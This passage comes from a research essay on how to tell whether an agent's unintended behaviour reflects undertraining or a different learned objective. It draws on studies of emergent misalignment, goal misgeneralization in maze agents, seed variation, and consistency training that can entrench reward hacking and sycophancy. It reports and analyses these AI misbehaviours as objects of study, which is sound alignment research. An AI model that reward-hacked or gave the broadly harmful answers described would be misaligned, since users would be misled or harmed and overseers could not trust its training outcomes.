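*SpecBench* also follows individual attempts, in which an agent revises its program over many steps. The typical gap never disappeared, and in several settings the largest gaps grew with further revision. This shows that more effort spent on the visible tests doesn't reliably close the gap. It doesn't show whether more training would, because the model's parameters stay fixed while the agent revises its program.

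### Misalignment after the task is learned

In the reward hacking experiments, training directly rewarded the behaviour that grew. The link is less direct in emergent misalignment, because the training examples contain only a narrow bad behaviour, such as insecure code, and none of the harmful answers on other subjects. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tracked emergent misalignment through training in 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model for one epoch on 5,400 examples of insecure code and trained a control copy on secure code. They used two random seeds for all but one of the models.

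The test used 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Each model completed every sentence three times, and another language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. A run counted as misaligned if its average score was significantly lower than the control's.

Two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both seeds. Three did so with one seed only, and the other seven never did. In total, 7 of 23 runs ended misaligned. For each of these, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint without significant misalignment and measured how much of the skill at writing insecure code the model had acquired by then:

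| Run | Share of final skill | Last such checkpoint, out of 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Base, seed 200 | 100% | step 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 100% | step 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 98.5% | step 36 |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 100 | 96.6% | step 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 93.3% | step 8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 87.2% | step 28 |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 75.1% | step 12 |

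In five of the seven runs, stopping at that checkpoint would have avoided significant misalignment and kept at least 90 per cent of the skill, and the average kept across all seven was 93 per cent. Misalignment therefore tended to appear after the model had nearly finished learning the task, and further training made its answers outside the task worse. This makes undertraining an unlikely cause.

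Misalignment came late relative to the task but not always late in the run. In DeepSeek-V3.1, it appeared after only a fifth of the steps. The start of misalignment is known only to within about a tenth of the run, whether checkpoints were saved every 5 steps, as Schreiber and Goldstein say, or every 4, as the multiples of 4 in the table suggest.

Wang and colleagues found a similar rise when they used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and computer code. As training went on, the models became more misaligned on unrelated questions. But later checkpoints also produced more incoherent answers, so for their main results the researchers used the last checkpoint at which less than 5 per cent of answers were incoherent. Without such a limit, a researcher could mistake a model that is becoming incoherent for one that is pursuing a harmful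 goal more strongly.

When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on datasets of ordinary human-written answers, misalignment and incoherence appeared together after only 5 to 10 steps. When they applied their limits on incoherence, misalignment was below 1 per cent for every dataset. The growth in misalignment here looks more like damage to the model than a new objective.

### Does early stopping show that misalignment is an artefact?

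Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is "an avoidable training artifact". Their results support the claim that it was avoidable in many of the runs on insecure code, but not that it is an artefact, if that means something less real than a learned tendency. Whenever one behaviour appears after another, stopping training in between avoids the later one. If the key collector learned to open chests by 100 million steps and to hoard keys by 150 million, stopping at 120 million would produce a well-behaved agent, but the hoarding at 150 million could still be the pursuit of a different objective. Similarly, a model can be both overtrained and misaligned.

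The definition of a safe checkpoint may also make early stopping look somewhat more effective than it is. A checkpoint counts as safe if its difference from the control has a p-value of at least 0.05, which can happen because the difference is small or because the measurement is noisy. At the end of training, one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base counted as unaffected although it scored 1.34 points below its control (p = 0.205), while a run of Qwen3-30B-Base counted as misaligned although it scored only 1.00 point below its control (p < 0.001). Because Schreiber and Goldstein searched backwards for the latest checkpoint that passed, a single noisy measurement could also make a misaligned stretch of training look safe.

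A more direct test of the claim was to give early-stopped models instructions designed to bring out misalignment, such as a system prompt telling the model to be evil. If early stopping had prevented the tendency from forming, these models should have responded like the controls. With the "evil" prompt, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 model gave misaligned answers 45 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the control and 74 per cent for the fully trained model. With prompts about secure or insecure code, the early-stopped model gave fewer misaligned answers than the control.

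Qwen3-235B responded very differently. With three hostile prompts, the early-stopped model gave misaligned answers 43 to 48 per cent of the time, close to the fully trained model's 52 to 53 per cent and about twice the control's 21 to 27 per cent. The completions work out at 240 for each percentage, and the sampling error of about 6 points either way is too small to explain the gap from the control. The tendency had apparently formed before the ordinary test could detect it. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that early stopping prevented misalignment in the other model but only suppressed its expression in Qwen3-235B.

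Wang and colleagues found another sign that internal changes can come before visible ones. They identified an internal feature of GPT-4o that is active on speech by toxic characters and can make the model misaligned when strengthened. When they fine-tuned the model on data in which 5 per cent of the examples were bad, this feature became more active, but the misalignment score stayed at zero until the share of bad examples was larger. This experiment varied the data and not the length of training, but an early checkpoint could similarly pass a behavioural test after the internal change had begun.

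Early stopping worked much less well when the training data resembled the test. Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned the 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all of them became misaligned. One had no safe checkpoint. In the other 11, the last safe checkpoint came after an average of 38.6 per cent of the training progress, measured this time by the training loss, and always before 90 per cent. If misalignment in the experiments with code was an artefact because it appeared late and was easy to avoid, then by the same reasoning it is not an artefact here, although the misaligned answers are of the same general kind.

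A smaller learning rate also left some misalignment behind. OpenAI's service for fine-tuning GPT-4o doesn't provide checkpoints from within a run, so Schreiber and Goldstein trained the model at 3 per cent of the default rate. It kept 97.7 per cent of the skill at writing insecure code, and its alignment gap from the control shrank from 2.38 to 0.56 points. The lower rate removed about three quarters of the misalignment, but the rest remained even though the model had learned almost nothing beyond what the task required.

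Misalignment that further training can easily reverse isn't necessarily an artefact either. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. When the model was retrained on correct health advice instead, the figure was 0.5 per cent, but by the end of a longer retraining run it still wrote insecure code more often than the model retrained on secure code. Dubiński and colleagues likewise found that the misalignment left after such retraining was easier to bring out with prompts that resembled the data that had caused it.

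A researcher who wants to use an early checkpoint of the key collector should therefore test it where a preference for keys is most likely to show. The simplest test is to start the agent right next to a surplus key, which it needs almost no skill to take. If the checkpoint from before the hoarding ignores the key and goes to a chest, stopping early may have prevented the preference from forming. If it takes the key, the preference had already formed, and stopping early only kept the agent from becoming skilled enough to act on it more often.

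## What do differences between random seeds show?

Suppose a researcher trains the key collector ten times, changing only the random seed, and measures each agent's detour rate in key-rich mazes. She may find that nearly all the agents hoard keys, that about half do, or that only one does. Each result suggests a different cause, but none is enough on its own to determine whether the agents are undertrained or have learned a different objective.

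### Agreement, a split or an outlier

If nearly all the runs share the behaviour, it is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run, and the cause is probably something the runs have in common. The task may make the unintended goal as useful as the intended one during training, as in mazes where keys are always scarce. The reward function may reinforce the behaviour. One feature may also be easier for the network to learn than another, as the dish was in Cheese on a Dish.

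The runs also share the same amount of training, so agreement between them doesn't prove that they have learned a different objective. By the earlier formula, a detour rate that starts near 100 per cent can look fixed for most of a run before it collapses, whatever the seed.

A split between seeds suggests that the task and the reward allow either option and that the network doesn't strongly favour one, so small random differences early in training decide the outcome. A split can also come from timing. If the detour disappears at 180 million steps in some runs and at 220 million in others, the checkpoints at 200 million will differ, even though all the runs end up the same.

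Competence and training return help to separate these cases. If the hoarders get a lower training return than the other agents, they may be undertrained or stalled. If both groups are equally competent, get the same return and keep their behaviour when trained for longer, they have probably settled on different solutions. It would then be wrong to call the difference noise, because each agent's behaviour is stable.

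A single outlier suggests that the task, reward and network strongly favour one result without guaranteeing it. The odd agent may have failed to learn, or it may be competently pursuing an unusual goal. Either way, it is weak evidence of what the training setup usually produces.

### The yellow gem and the red line

In one of their maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 tests, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to reach it. They report that the behaviour was consistent across several seeds. If the designers wanted the agent to find lines, it had learned a different objective.

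In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) repeated the experiment with many more agents. They first noticed that the gem was often easier to see than the line in the original test. The game shrinks its image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it, which made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. In many tests, the agent may have gone for the only object it could see.

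They therefore built a simpler version with 5-by-5 mazes, pure colours and no dead ends, so that the agent could always reach either object without crossing the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a GPU instead of 40 hours. They trained 100 agents for 10 million steps each, changing only the seed, and tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured competence by the average number of steps an agent took to reach either object. A trained agent typically needed 4 steps and a random one 96. The average can mislead, because an agent that needs 4 steps in 60 per cent of levels and gets stuck for 500 in the rest averages about 202, which looks worse than random. They found that this pattern was rare.

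The researchers measured preference by how often the agent reached one object before the other. To estimate how often an agent steps on an object by accident, they placed an invisible object in mazes with a yellow line. An agent heading for the line stepped on the invisible object first about 20 per cent of the time, so they treated 80 per cent, not 100, as a full preference. Some agents trained on red lines exceeded 80 per cent when the alternative was a blue or green line, perhaps because they avoided that line as if it were a wall.

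Most of the 100 agents remained competent and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. Several were competent but had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested the same agents with a green line in place of the red one, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. The agreement between seeds therefore depended on the objects used in the test.

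### The colour channel explanation

The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. All three work equally well in training.

An agent that relies on the red channel sees the yellow gem but not the green line, so it goes for the gem. In the green channel, a green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training, so an agent that relies on green tends to choose the line. An apparent preference for shape over colour can therefore come from which channel the agent happens to rely on.

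To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, where a red line doesn't appear in the green channel. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. If the channel explanation is right, the agents that prefer green to red should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, since they can hardly see the red line. The two preferences were clearly related, with an R² of 0.56, so one accounts for 56 per cent of the variation in the other.

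The remaining 44 per cent needs another explanation. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background, where the line is visible through only one channel. They expected these agents to agree, but the agents again split roughly evenly when offered a yellow line and a red gem. The researchers say they can't explain this result.

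Undertraining probably didn't cause the split between channels. The agents were already competent, and more training on yellow lines wouldn't push them to switch channels. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek didn't extend the runs, so we don't know whether the preferences would have drifted.

### Outliers among 512 agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels and so gives the network more ways to solve the task. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair. Only Agent-439 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Agent-2875 did worse than a random agent when each of the two lines was visible in only one channel.

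Sampling error in the tests can't explain a strong preference like Agent-439's, because with 1,000 levels the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points. The search for outliers is a greater concern, because the researchers looked through 22 measurements for each of 512 agents with several statistical tools, and such a search will always find something unusual. For example, Agent-6406 slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan. All three rates were between 45 and 50 per cent, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek think this circular preference is almost certainly an accident of measurement. Testing an outlier again on new levels would show whether its behaviour is real.

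A researcher who finds one competent key hoarder among many ordinary agents can conclude that her training setup can produce one, but she has only a rough idea of how often. One case in 512 runs, for example, is compatible with a true frequency from about one in 20,000 to one in 90, using a 95 per cent interval.

### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues give a general account of such splits. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data of the kind used in training. These models may still behave very differently on other data, and the training procedure provides no basis for choosing between them.

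One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Each infected person passes on the disease at a rate β and stays infectious for D days on average, so infections at first grow at the rate

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

Early data reveal only the difference β − 1/D. Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.2 a day. Both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 fit perfectly, but the first pair gives a peak with about 30 per cent of the population infected, and the second about 4.5 per cent. The point where a fitting program starts its search determines which forecast it produces.

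D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with a structural conflict, in which the best solution for the training data is wrong for the new situation. Identically trained models should all fail in the same way under a structural conflict, but should differ under underspecification. In practice, though, underspecified models can also agree, because the network's biases can push every run in the same direction even when the training data leaves a choice open. Keys and Chests may be an example, since the seeds agreed even though nothing in its training mazes penalises either goal.

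They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test images, accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, accuracy averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. Pairs of classifiers disagreed on 16 per cent of ordinary images, but on 51 per cent of images showing familiar objects in unusual settings.

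D'Amour and colleagues check three things before they attribute such a spread to underspecification, and the same checks apply to the key collector. The differences in detour rate should be large compared with the differences in training return. An agent's return should not predict its detour rate; if it does, some agents may simply have learned the task better. The differences in detour rate should also be greater than the test's sampling error.

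### Seed variation in language models

More recent work shows how agreement between language models changes during training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models at successive checkpoints by their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w)\,\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

Here p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that two models give to w as the next token (a word or part of a word). The divergence is zero if both models give every token the same probability.

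Fehlauer and colleagues found that models trained from different random seeds go through four phases. At first, the models give all tokens similar probabilities. They then rapidly become more alike, and after that they rapidly diverge. In the last phase, all but the smaller models slowly converge again, and larger models do so faster.

The models in the first phase agree because they have hardly learned anything, which is the clearest case of agreement through shared undertraining. The seeds grew more alike for a period and then diverged sharply, so researchers should compare them at several checkpoints, because the result at a single one could depend heavily on which they chose.

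Results from different seeds also match more closely for some parts of a model's behaviour than for others. Fehlauer and colleagues found that frequent tokens, and function words such as "the" and "of", converged faster and more reliably than rare tokens and content words. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the three runs that all reasoned in Greek differed in how often the model never wrote the requested answer line, from 3 to 41 per cent of cases. With a single run, the researchers might have concluded either that the problem was negligible or that it was severe.

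Training runs with different seeds sometimes change in the same direction but by different amounts. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated each fine-tuning run five times with different seeds. Harmfulness rose substantially in every case, which suggests that the training was responsible. But in the most extreme case, a small Llama model fine-tuned for four epochs could end with a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

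Control runs make agreement between seeds easier to interpret because they show how much a behaviour drifts without its suspected cause. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 with five seeds on data meant to change its preference between two sentence structures. The preference moved in the predicted direction with every seed, and the smallest shift was four times the largest shift in the control runs.

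### Consistency training

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) reports a much less uniform result. Consistency training teaches a model to give similar outputs across related prompts or repeated samples. Africa and Mani first fine-tuned open models to misbehave in a particular way, such as reward hacking or agreeing with users' wrong answers, and then tested whether consistency training strengthened or weakened the behaviour. They used five seeds for each model with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

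One method, Diverse-Decoding, generates three answers to each prompt in different ways and trains the model on the one a separate ranking model scores highest. It reduced reward hacking by 27.7 percentage points on average, but the standard deviation was 28.6 points, and reward hacking increased in about a fifth of the runs. The standard deviation exceeded the average change for most combinations of method and behaviour, so Africa and Mani mainly report the share of runs in which misbehaviour fell.

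The 25 runs come from five models, so this spread may not be due only to the seeds. For three of the models, Africa and Mani list reductions in reward hacking of 61.3, 44.7 and 36.7 points. If these are averages over the five seeds, reward hacking in the other two models must have risen by about 2 points on average to give the overall reduction of 27.7. Differences between models would then account for at least 80 per cent of the variance, and the typical spread between seeds of the same model would be no more than about 13 points. The runs in which reward hacking increased may have come mostly from one or two models.

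Africa and Mani had the resources to run only one seed per method on the two models with 70 billion parameters. Reward hacking increased in all ten runs, but these were five methods applied to two models, so they are much weaker evidence than ten independent repetitions would be.

Africa and Mani also left out runs in which the initial fine-tuning had failed to produce the misbehaviour. This makes sense for measuring how consistency training changes the misbehaviour, but the remaining runs can't show how reliably the initial fine-tuning produces it. They dropped a fifth kind of misbehaviour because it appeared in fewer than 20 per cent of the 25 initial runs.

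### Weights, data order and levels

A seed usually fixes several things at once. In the maze study by Ramanauskas and Şimşek, it determined both the network's initial weights and the training levels, so we can't tell which of them led an agent to rely on the red or the green channel. To find out, a researcher can give each source of randomness its own seed, then train one set of agents with different initial weights on the same levels and another set with the same initial weights on different levels. A third set can keep the same initial weights and levels but change the order of the levels.

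Reinforcement learning makes it hard to hold the data completely fixed, because an agent's actions determine what it experiences. Two agents given the same list of levels may spend different amounts of time on each level. The agent also chooses its actions at random during training, and that random choice needs its own seed. Repeating a run with every seed fixed shows how much variation comes from other causes, such as small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers.

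Varying one source at a time can still mislead if the sources interact. The following invented results show how often nine maze agents choose the gem:

| Initial weights | Levels 1 | Levels 2 | Levels 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79% | 77% | 80% |
| B | 22% | 25% | 21% |
| C | 78% | 24% | 51% |

A researcher who varied only the levels, starting from weights A, would conclude that the levels have no effect, even though they decide the outcome with weights C. She can avoid this mistake by training every combination, but that requires more runs, and she needs at least two per combination to distinguish an interaction from leftover randomness.

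Language models are often pretrained on general text and then fine-tuned on a task, and each stage has its own seed. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each of the five versions 20 times per task. They measured accuracy and how strongly each model's associations between gender and occupation correlated with real employment figures. In a task that scores how similar two sentences are, this correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although accuracy varied little and hardly predicted the correlation.

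They report an F statistic, which compares the variance between pretraining runs with the variance within them. With 20 fine-tuning runs in each group, it gives an estimate of how the two stages contribute:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{pretraining}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{fine-tuning}}} \approx \frac{F - 1}{20}$$

| Measure | F | Share of variance from the pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity, accuracy | 5.66 | 19% |
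| Sentence similarity, gender correlation | 9.66 | 30% |
| Pronoun task, accuracy | 48.98 | 71% |
| Pronoun task, gender correlation | 7.91 | 26% |

These shares are rough because there were only five pretraining runs. For the gender correlation in sentence similarity, a standard 95 per cent interval runs from about 10 to 80 per cent. But the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds both clearly matter, so a study that varied only the fine-tuning seed would have missed part of the variation.

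The fine-tuning seed changes both the order of the training batches and the initial values of the parameters that fine-tuning adds or resets (*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, 2025). *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites earlier work on BERT in which both contributed to the differences between runs.

### When retraining costs too much

Repeating only the last stage of training is often feasible. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) fine-tuned the same three models with two seeds, and notes that this does not measure variation from independent pretraining. Still, the original model scored slightly higher than one of its modified versions with the first seed and slightly lower with the second, so one seed was not enough to rank them.

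When there are very few runs, how a researcher combines them also matters. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* used three seeds and summarised the results by their average and by a majority vote on the direction of each bias. A vote of two to one gives the same answer as three to zero, so a researcher looking for disagreement between seeds should also report each run.

She can also use models that others have already trained. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to an existing family of language models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. The paper found training largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. If a behaviour also occurs in these models, she can see how much it varies between seeds without doing any pretraining herself.

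Using a smaller model or a simpler environment makes many more runs possible, as in the maze study, but the results may not apply to larger models or more complex environments. The smaller models that Fehlauer and colleagues studied never converged again after diverging across seeds, so results from small models may lead researchers to overestimate how much larger ones differ. The direction of an effect can also change with model size. Africa and Mani applied five consistency training methods to both smaller models and their largest ones. These methods reduced reward hacking in 58 per cent of the runs with smaller models but in none of the runs with the largest.

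A researcher with only one model can still test it more thoroughly. A few mazes with red, green and yellow objects would show which colour channel the agent relies on, without retraining, but not whether another seed would have produced the same agent. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend treating the result of such a test as applying to one checkpoint, not to the architecture or the learning algorithm.

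## How should the evidence be combined, and which tests should follow?

Checkpoints, seeds and longer runs each make some explanations of a detour more probable and others less, but they rarely leave only one. Bayes' rule is a way to add up such evidence. The researcher gives each explanation E a prior probability, which is how plausible she finds it before the test, and a likelihood, which is how probable the result would be if that explanation were true. Her updated estimate, the posterior probability, is

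$$P(E_i \mid \text{result}) = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid E_i)\,P(E_i)}{\sum_j P(\text{result} \mid E_j)\,P(E_j)}$$

Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter. If two explanations predict a result equally well, the result leaves the odds between them unchanged.

### An invented case

This case and its numbers are invented. After 200 million training steps, a key-collecting agent fetches more keys than it needs in 60 per cent of mazes with many keys. It has a recurrent network like the Sokoban agent's, so walking to a key might give it time to plan. Restart tests have ruled out stalled training. The remaining explanations are undertraining, a different objective, a useful detour and a habit that training doesn't penalise.

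The explanations must be mutually exclusive for the calculation to work, but an agent can be undertrained and also temporarily have a different objective. "Undertraining" here therefore means that the agent's detour would eventually fade if the same training continued, whatever the agent pursues in the meantime.

The researcher extends the run to 800 million steps, four times the original training. She decides beforehand to count the detour as persisting if its rate stays above 45 per cent, and it does. She gives this result a likelihood of only 0.1 if undertraining is the cause. By the earlier formula, a detour rate that had fallen from 90 to 60 per cent in the first 200 million steps would be about 4 per cent after 800 million. She doesn't go below 0.1 because the agent might learn much more slowly than the formula implies. She gives the result a likelihood of 0.8 or 0.9 under the other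 three explanations, because the training mazes contain no surplus keys and so never penalise fetching them.

For undertraining, the prior times the likelihood is 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.05. The four products add up to 0.465, so the posterior is 0.05/0.465 ≈ 0.11.

| | Undertraining | Different objective | Useful detour | Unpenalised habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Likelihood that the detour persists | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
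| Posterior | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Likelihood that the agent fetches distant keys | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Posterior after both results | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Undertraining goes from the most probable explanation to the least, but the other three remain close in probability. A different objective is now the most probable at 0.34, mainly because it had a higher prior probability than the other two. Quadrupling the training again would probably do little to separate these three, since they all predict the same result.

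She therefore changes the mazes instead, moving the surplus keys from about 5 steps away to about 25, and the agent still fetches them. An agent that pursues keys should usually do this, so that explanation gets a likelihood of 0.9. An agent that only needs time to plan could get that time from a shorter walk, and a half-trained agent would often lose its way, so both of those explanations get 0.2. Habit gets 0.4, because a habit of stepping towards nearby keys would not take the agent 25 steps, but a habit of heading for any visible key might.

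### How much depends on one number

The 0.4 is a guess about what habits look like, so two careful people could draw different conclusions from the same episodes. If the researcher thinks of a habit as a short-range reflex, she might put 0.1 instead, and the probability of a different objective rises from 0.62 to 0.75. If she thinks a habit could work across the whole maze, she might put 0.9. A different objective then gets 0.48 and a habit 0.41, so the test barely helps to tell them apart.

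She can replace part of this judgement with measurement by running the distance test on agents whose history she knows. For example, she could train 20 agents with an explicit reward for every key and stop another 20 early in ordinary training. The share of each group that fetches distant keys would give a rough likelihood. The check is imperfect because an agent rewarded for keys may behave differently from one that came to pursue them as a by-product. Habits are harder to produce on purpose, so the 0.4 would probably remain the least reliable number in the table.

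Counting similar results as separate evidence is a more serious mistake than a slightly wrong likelihood. The distance test favours a different objective over a habit by 0.9 to 0.4, a factor of 2.25. If the researcher repeated it in ten similar mazes and multiplied the factors, the odds would shift by a factor of about 3,300. But an agent with a long-range habit would fetch the key in all ten mazes, so the repetitions mostly confirm that the first result wasn't a fluke. For the same reason, the likelihoods for each new test must account for the earlier results. An undertrained agent that still has its detour after 800 million steps is an unusually slow learner, so she should ask what such an agent would do with distant keys.

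### What each follow-up test can separate

Four kinds of test change something that the explanations treat differently:

| Test | Result | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the surplus keys | Agent still walks to where they were | Habit tied to a place or route; keys are not the target |
| | Agent goes straight to the chests | Keys cause the detour, as a goal or as a trigger |
| Raise the cost of the detour at test time | Detour continues at any cost | Strong preference for keys, or a habit that ignores costs |
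| | Detour stops once the cost is high | Weak preference, useful detour, or limited skill |
| Raise the cost and retrain | Detour fades and the agent opens as many chests as before | Useful detour unlikely; the other three remain |
| | Detour fades and the agent opens fewer chests | Useful detour |
| Supply the suspected benefit another way | Detour stops | Useful detour |
| | Detour continues | The suspected benefit is not the reason |

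Moving or removing a possible target can help show which target an agent is pursuing. Langosco and colleagues tested this with their CoinRun agent, which runs past the coin to the end of the level. Every training level ended in a wall, so the agent could have learned either to move right or to reach the wall. They made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it kept moving right, through the wall. This counts heavily against reaching the wall as the agent's goal. It doesn't show whether the agent has a goal of moving right or a habit of pressing right whenever the way is clear, because either would take it through the wall.

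The researcher needs to test whether the key collector pursues keys flexibly or responds to them in a fixed way. She could block the usual way to a key with a wall and leave open a route that at first leads away from it. An agent that plans its way to keys should take the new route, while one that steps towards the nearest key should get stuck against the wall. If the agent gets stuck, she also has to check whether it can take such a route to a chest, since it may lack the skill to take detours.

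These changes should leave everything else the same, which is hard to ensure. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), an earlier report by jbkjr and Langosco on the AI Alignment Forum, analysed several agents. Jacob Hilton pointed out in a reply that one of them had trained on a slightly different version of CoinRun from the one used for the test levels, so the test had changed the agent's surroundings more than jbkjr and Langosco had realised.

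### Raising the cost

At test time the agent's parameters are fixed and it usually doesn't observe its reward, so subtracting 5 points for each surplus key would change the score but not the behaviour. The added penalty has to come from something the agent can respond to, such as a longer route or a chest that visibly disappears if the agent takes too long. It also has to resemble something from training, because otherwise the agent may not react to it, whatever its goal is.

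Even a long route may reduce the agent's reward only slightly under the discount factor used in training. At γ = 0.999, delaying the last chest by 20 steps lowers its discounted value by about 2 per cent. An agent that discounted this way would make the trip if it valued a key at more than 2 per cent of a chest. The distance test in the invented case can therefore show that the agent doesn't ignore keys, but not that it values them highly.

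Retraining changes the agent itself. The researcher can put surplus keys into some of the training mazes and penalise the agent for each one it picks up. In the earlier formula, this makes both D and f greater than zero, so training now pushes against the detour. That push acts on both a habit and a different objective, so she can't tell which the agent had from the fact that the detour fades. Fading doesn't show that the agent was undertrained either, because the training has changed. If the detour was useful, performance should drop when it fades, at least until the agent finds a substitute. The Sokoban researchers used retraining in the opposite way, by reducing the penalty for a substitute for circling.

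For these reasons she should test the original first, then retrain a copy. Testing the copy in new surroundings afterwards can still be informative. If the copy avoids surplus keys in the mazes that penalised them but crosses other kinds of maze to reach them, the retraining has taught it when to hold back, and its preference for keys may have survived.

### Choosing the next test

In the invented case, the suspected benefit of the detour is time to plan. The researcher could test this by giving the agent several rounds of computation before its first move and seeing whether it still fetches the surplus keys. The useful-detour explanation now has a probability of only 0.10, so even ruling it out would raise the probability of a different objective only from 0.62 to 0.69. Ruling out a habit would raise it to 0.81. The blocked-route test is therefore the better next test, unless the thinking-time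 test takes so little work that she may as well run both.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm for choosing the next test. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Their algorithm keeps the set of all reward functions that fit the behaviour so far, then picks the available maze that would shrink this set the most in the worst case. They prove that this comes close to the best possible sequence of tests while using only a logarithmic factor more tests.

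A single maze, even a well-chosen one, is a poor substitute for a sequence of mazes. In simulations on 10-by-10 grids, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best single-maze method still had an average error of more than 5 for the square it misjudged most.

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also chooses successive environments, but mainly for learning from human experts, whose demonstrations are expensive. A researcher with a trained agent can run it through thousands of mazes with little compute, so she doesn't need to be very selective about those tests. She needs to choose retraining experiments more carefully, because a poor choice there wastes much more compute.

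### Several goals can fit the same behaviour

Amin and Singh separate two reasons why behaviour may fail to identify a reward function. One is only a matter of how we write the reward down. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to the reward for every square, doesn't change what the agent should do. They also put the constant reward in this group, because it makes every behaviour equally good.

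The other reason is a lack of suitable experiments. In one of their examples, an agent takes the shortest route to square x and passes square y on the way. It may value only x, or also value y a little. By moving the walls, an experimenter can find out that the agent values y, and then that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If its discount factor were 0.8, that preference would make y worth at least 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21 times as much as x. The same problem arises when keys lie on the way to chests, and moving the keys away from the chests solves it in the same way.

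Amin and Singh can recover the agent's whole reward function, apart from its scale and zero point, if they have complete freedom to design environments. They first offer the agent choices between pairs of squares to find the best and worst. For each other square, they then offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst squares, and adjust the odds until they know how much that square is worth to the agent. Many of these comparisons fit into one environment, so measuring 100 squares to a precision of 1 per cent would take about 21 environments.

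All of this assumes that the agent behaves optimally. An undertrained agent doesn't, and the researcher is partly trying to find out whether the key collector is undertrained.

### Poor planning or a different goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption of optimal behaviour. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns a reward into behaviour, including all its mistakes. The policy is then

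$$\pi = p(R)$$

An observer sees only the policy, π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward. The key collector could have a good planner and the reward "collect keys", or the reward "open chests" and a planner that fails to stop collecting keys in time. The first pair describes a different objective, and the second could describe undertraining. The second planner's fault can be defined so that both pairs produce the same actions in every maze, so testing the agent in more mazes may not distinguish them.

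Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation can also fail to settle the matter. One very simple pair combines a reward of 1 for whatever the agent already does with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward. Another is made by taking any pair and reversing both the reward and the planner. For example, "it wants keys and seeks them well" becomes "it wants to avoid keys and always does the opposite of what it should", which takes hardly any more words and predicts the same behaviour.

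Their argument is about humans, and part of it applies only weakly to maze agents. They argue, without proof, that any sensible account of a person's values and biases must be complicated, so choosing the simplest account would miss it. A sensible account of a maze agent may be quite short. The reversed pair is still a problem for maze agents, though, and people who reject it do so for reasons other than the agent's behaviour.

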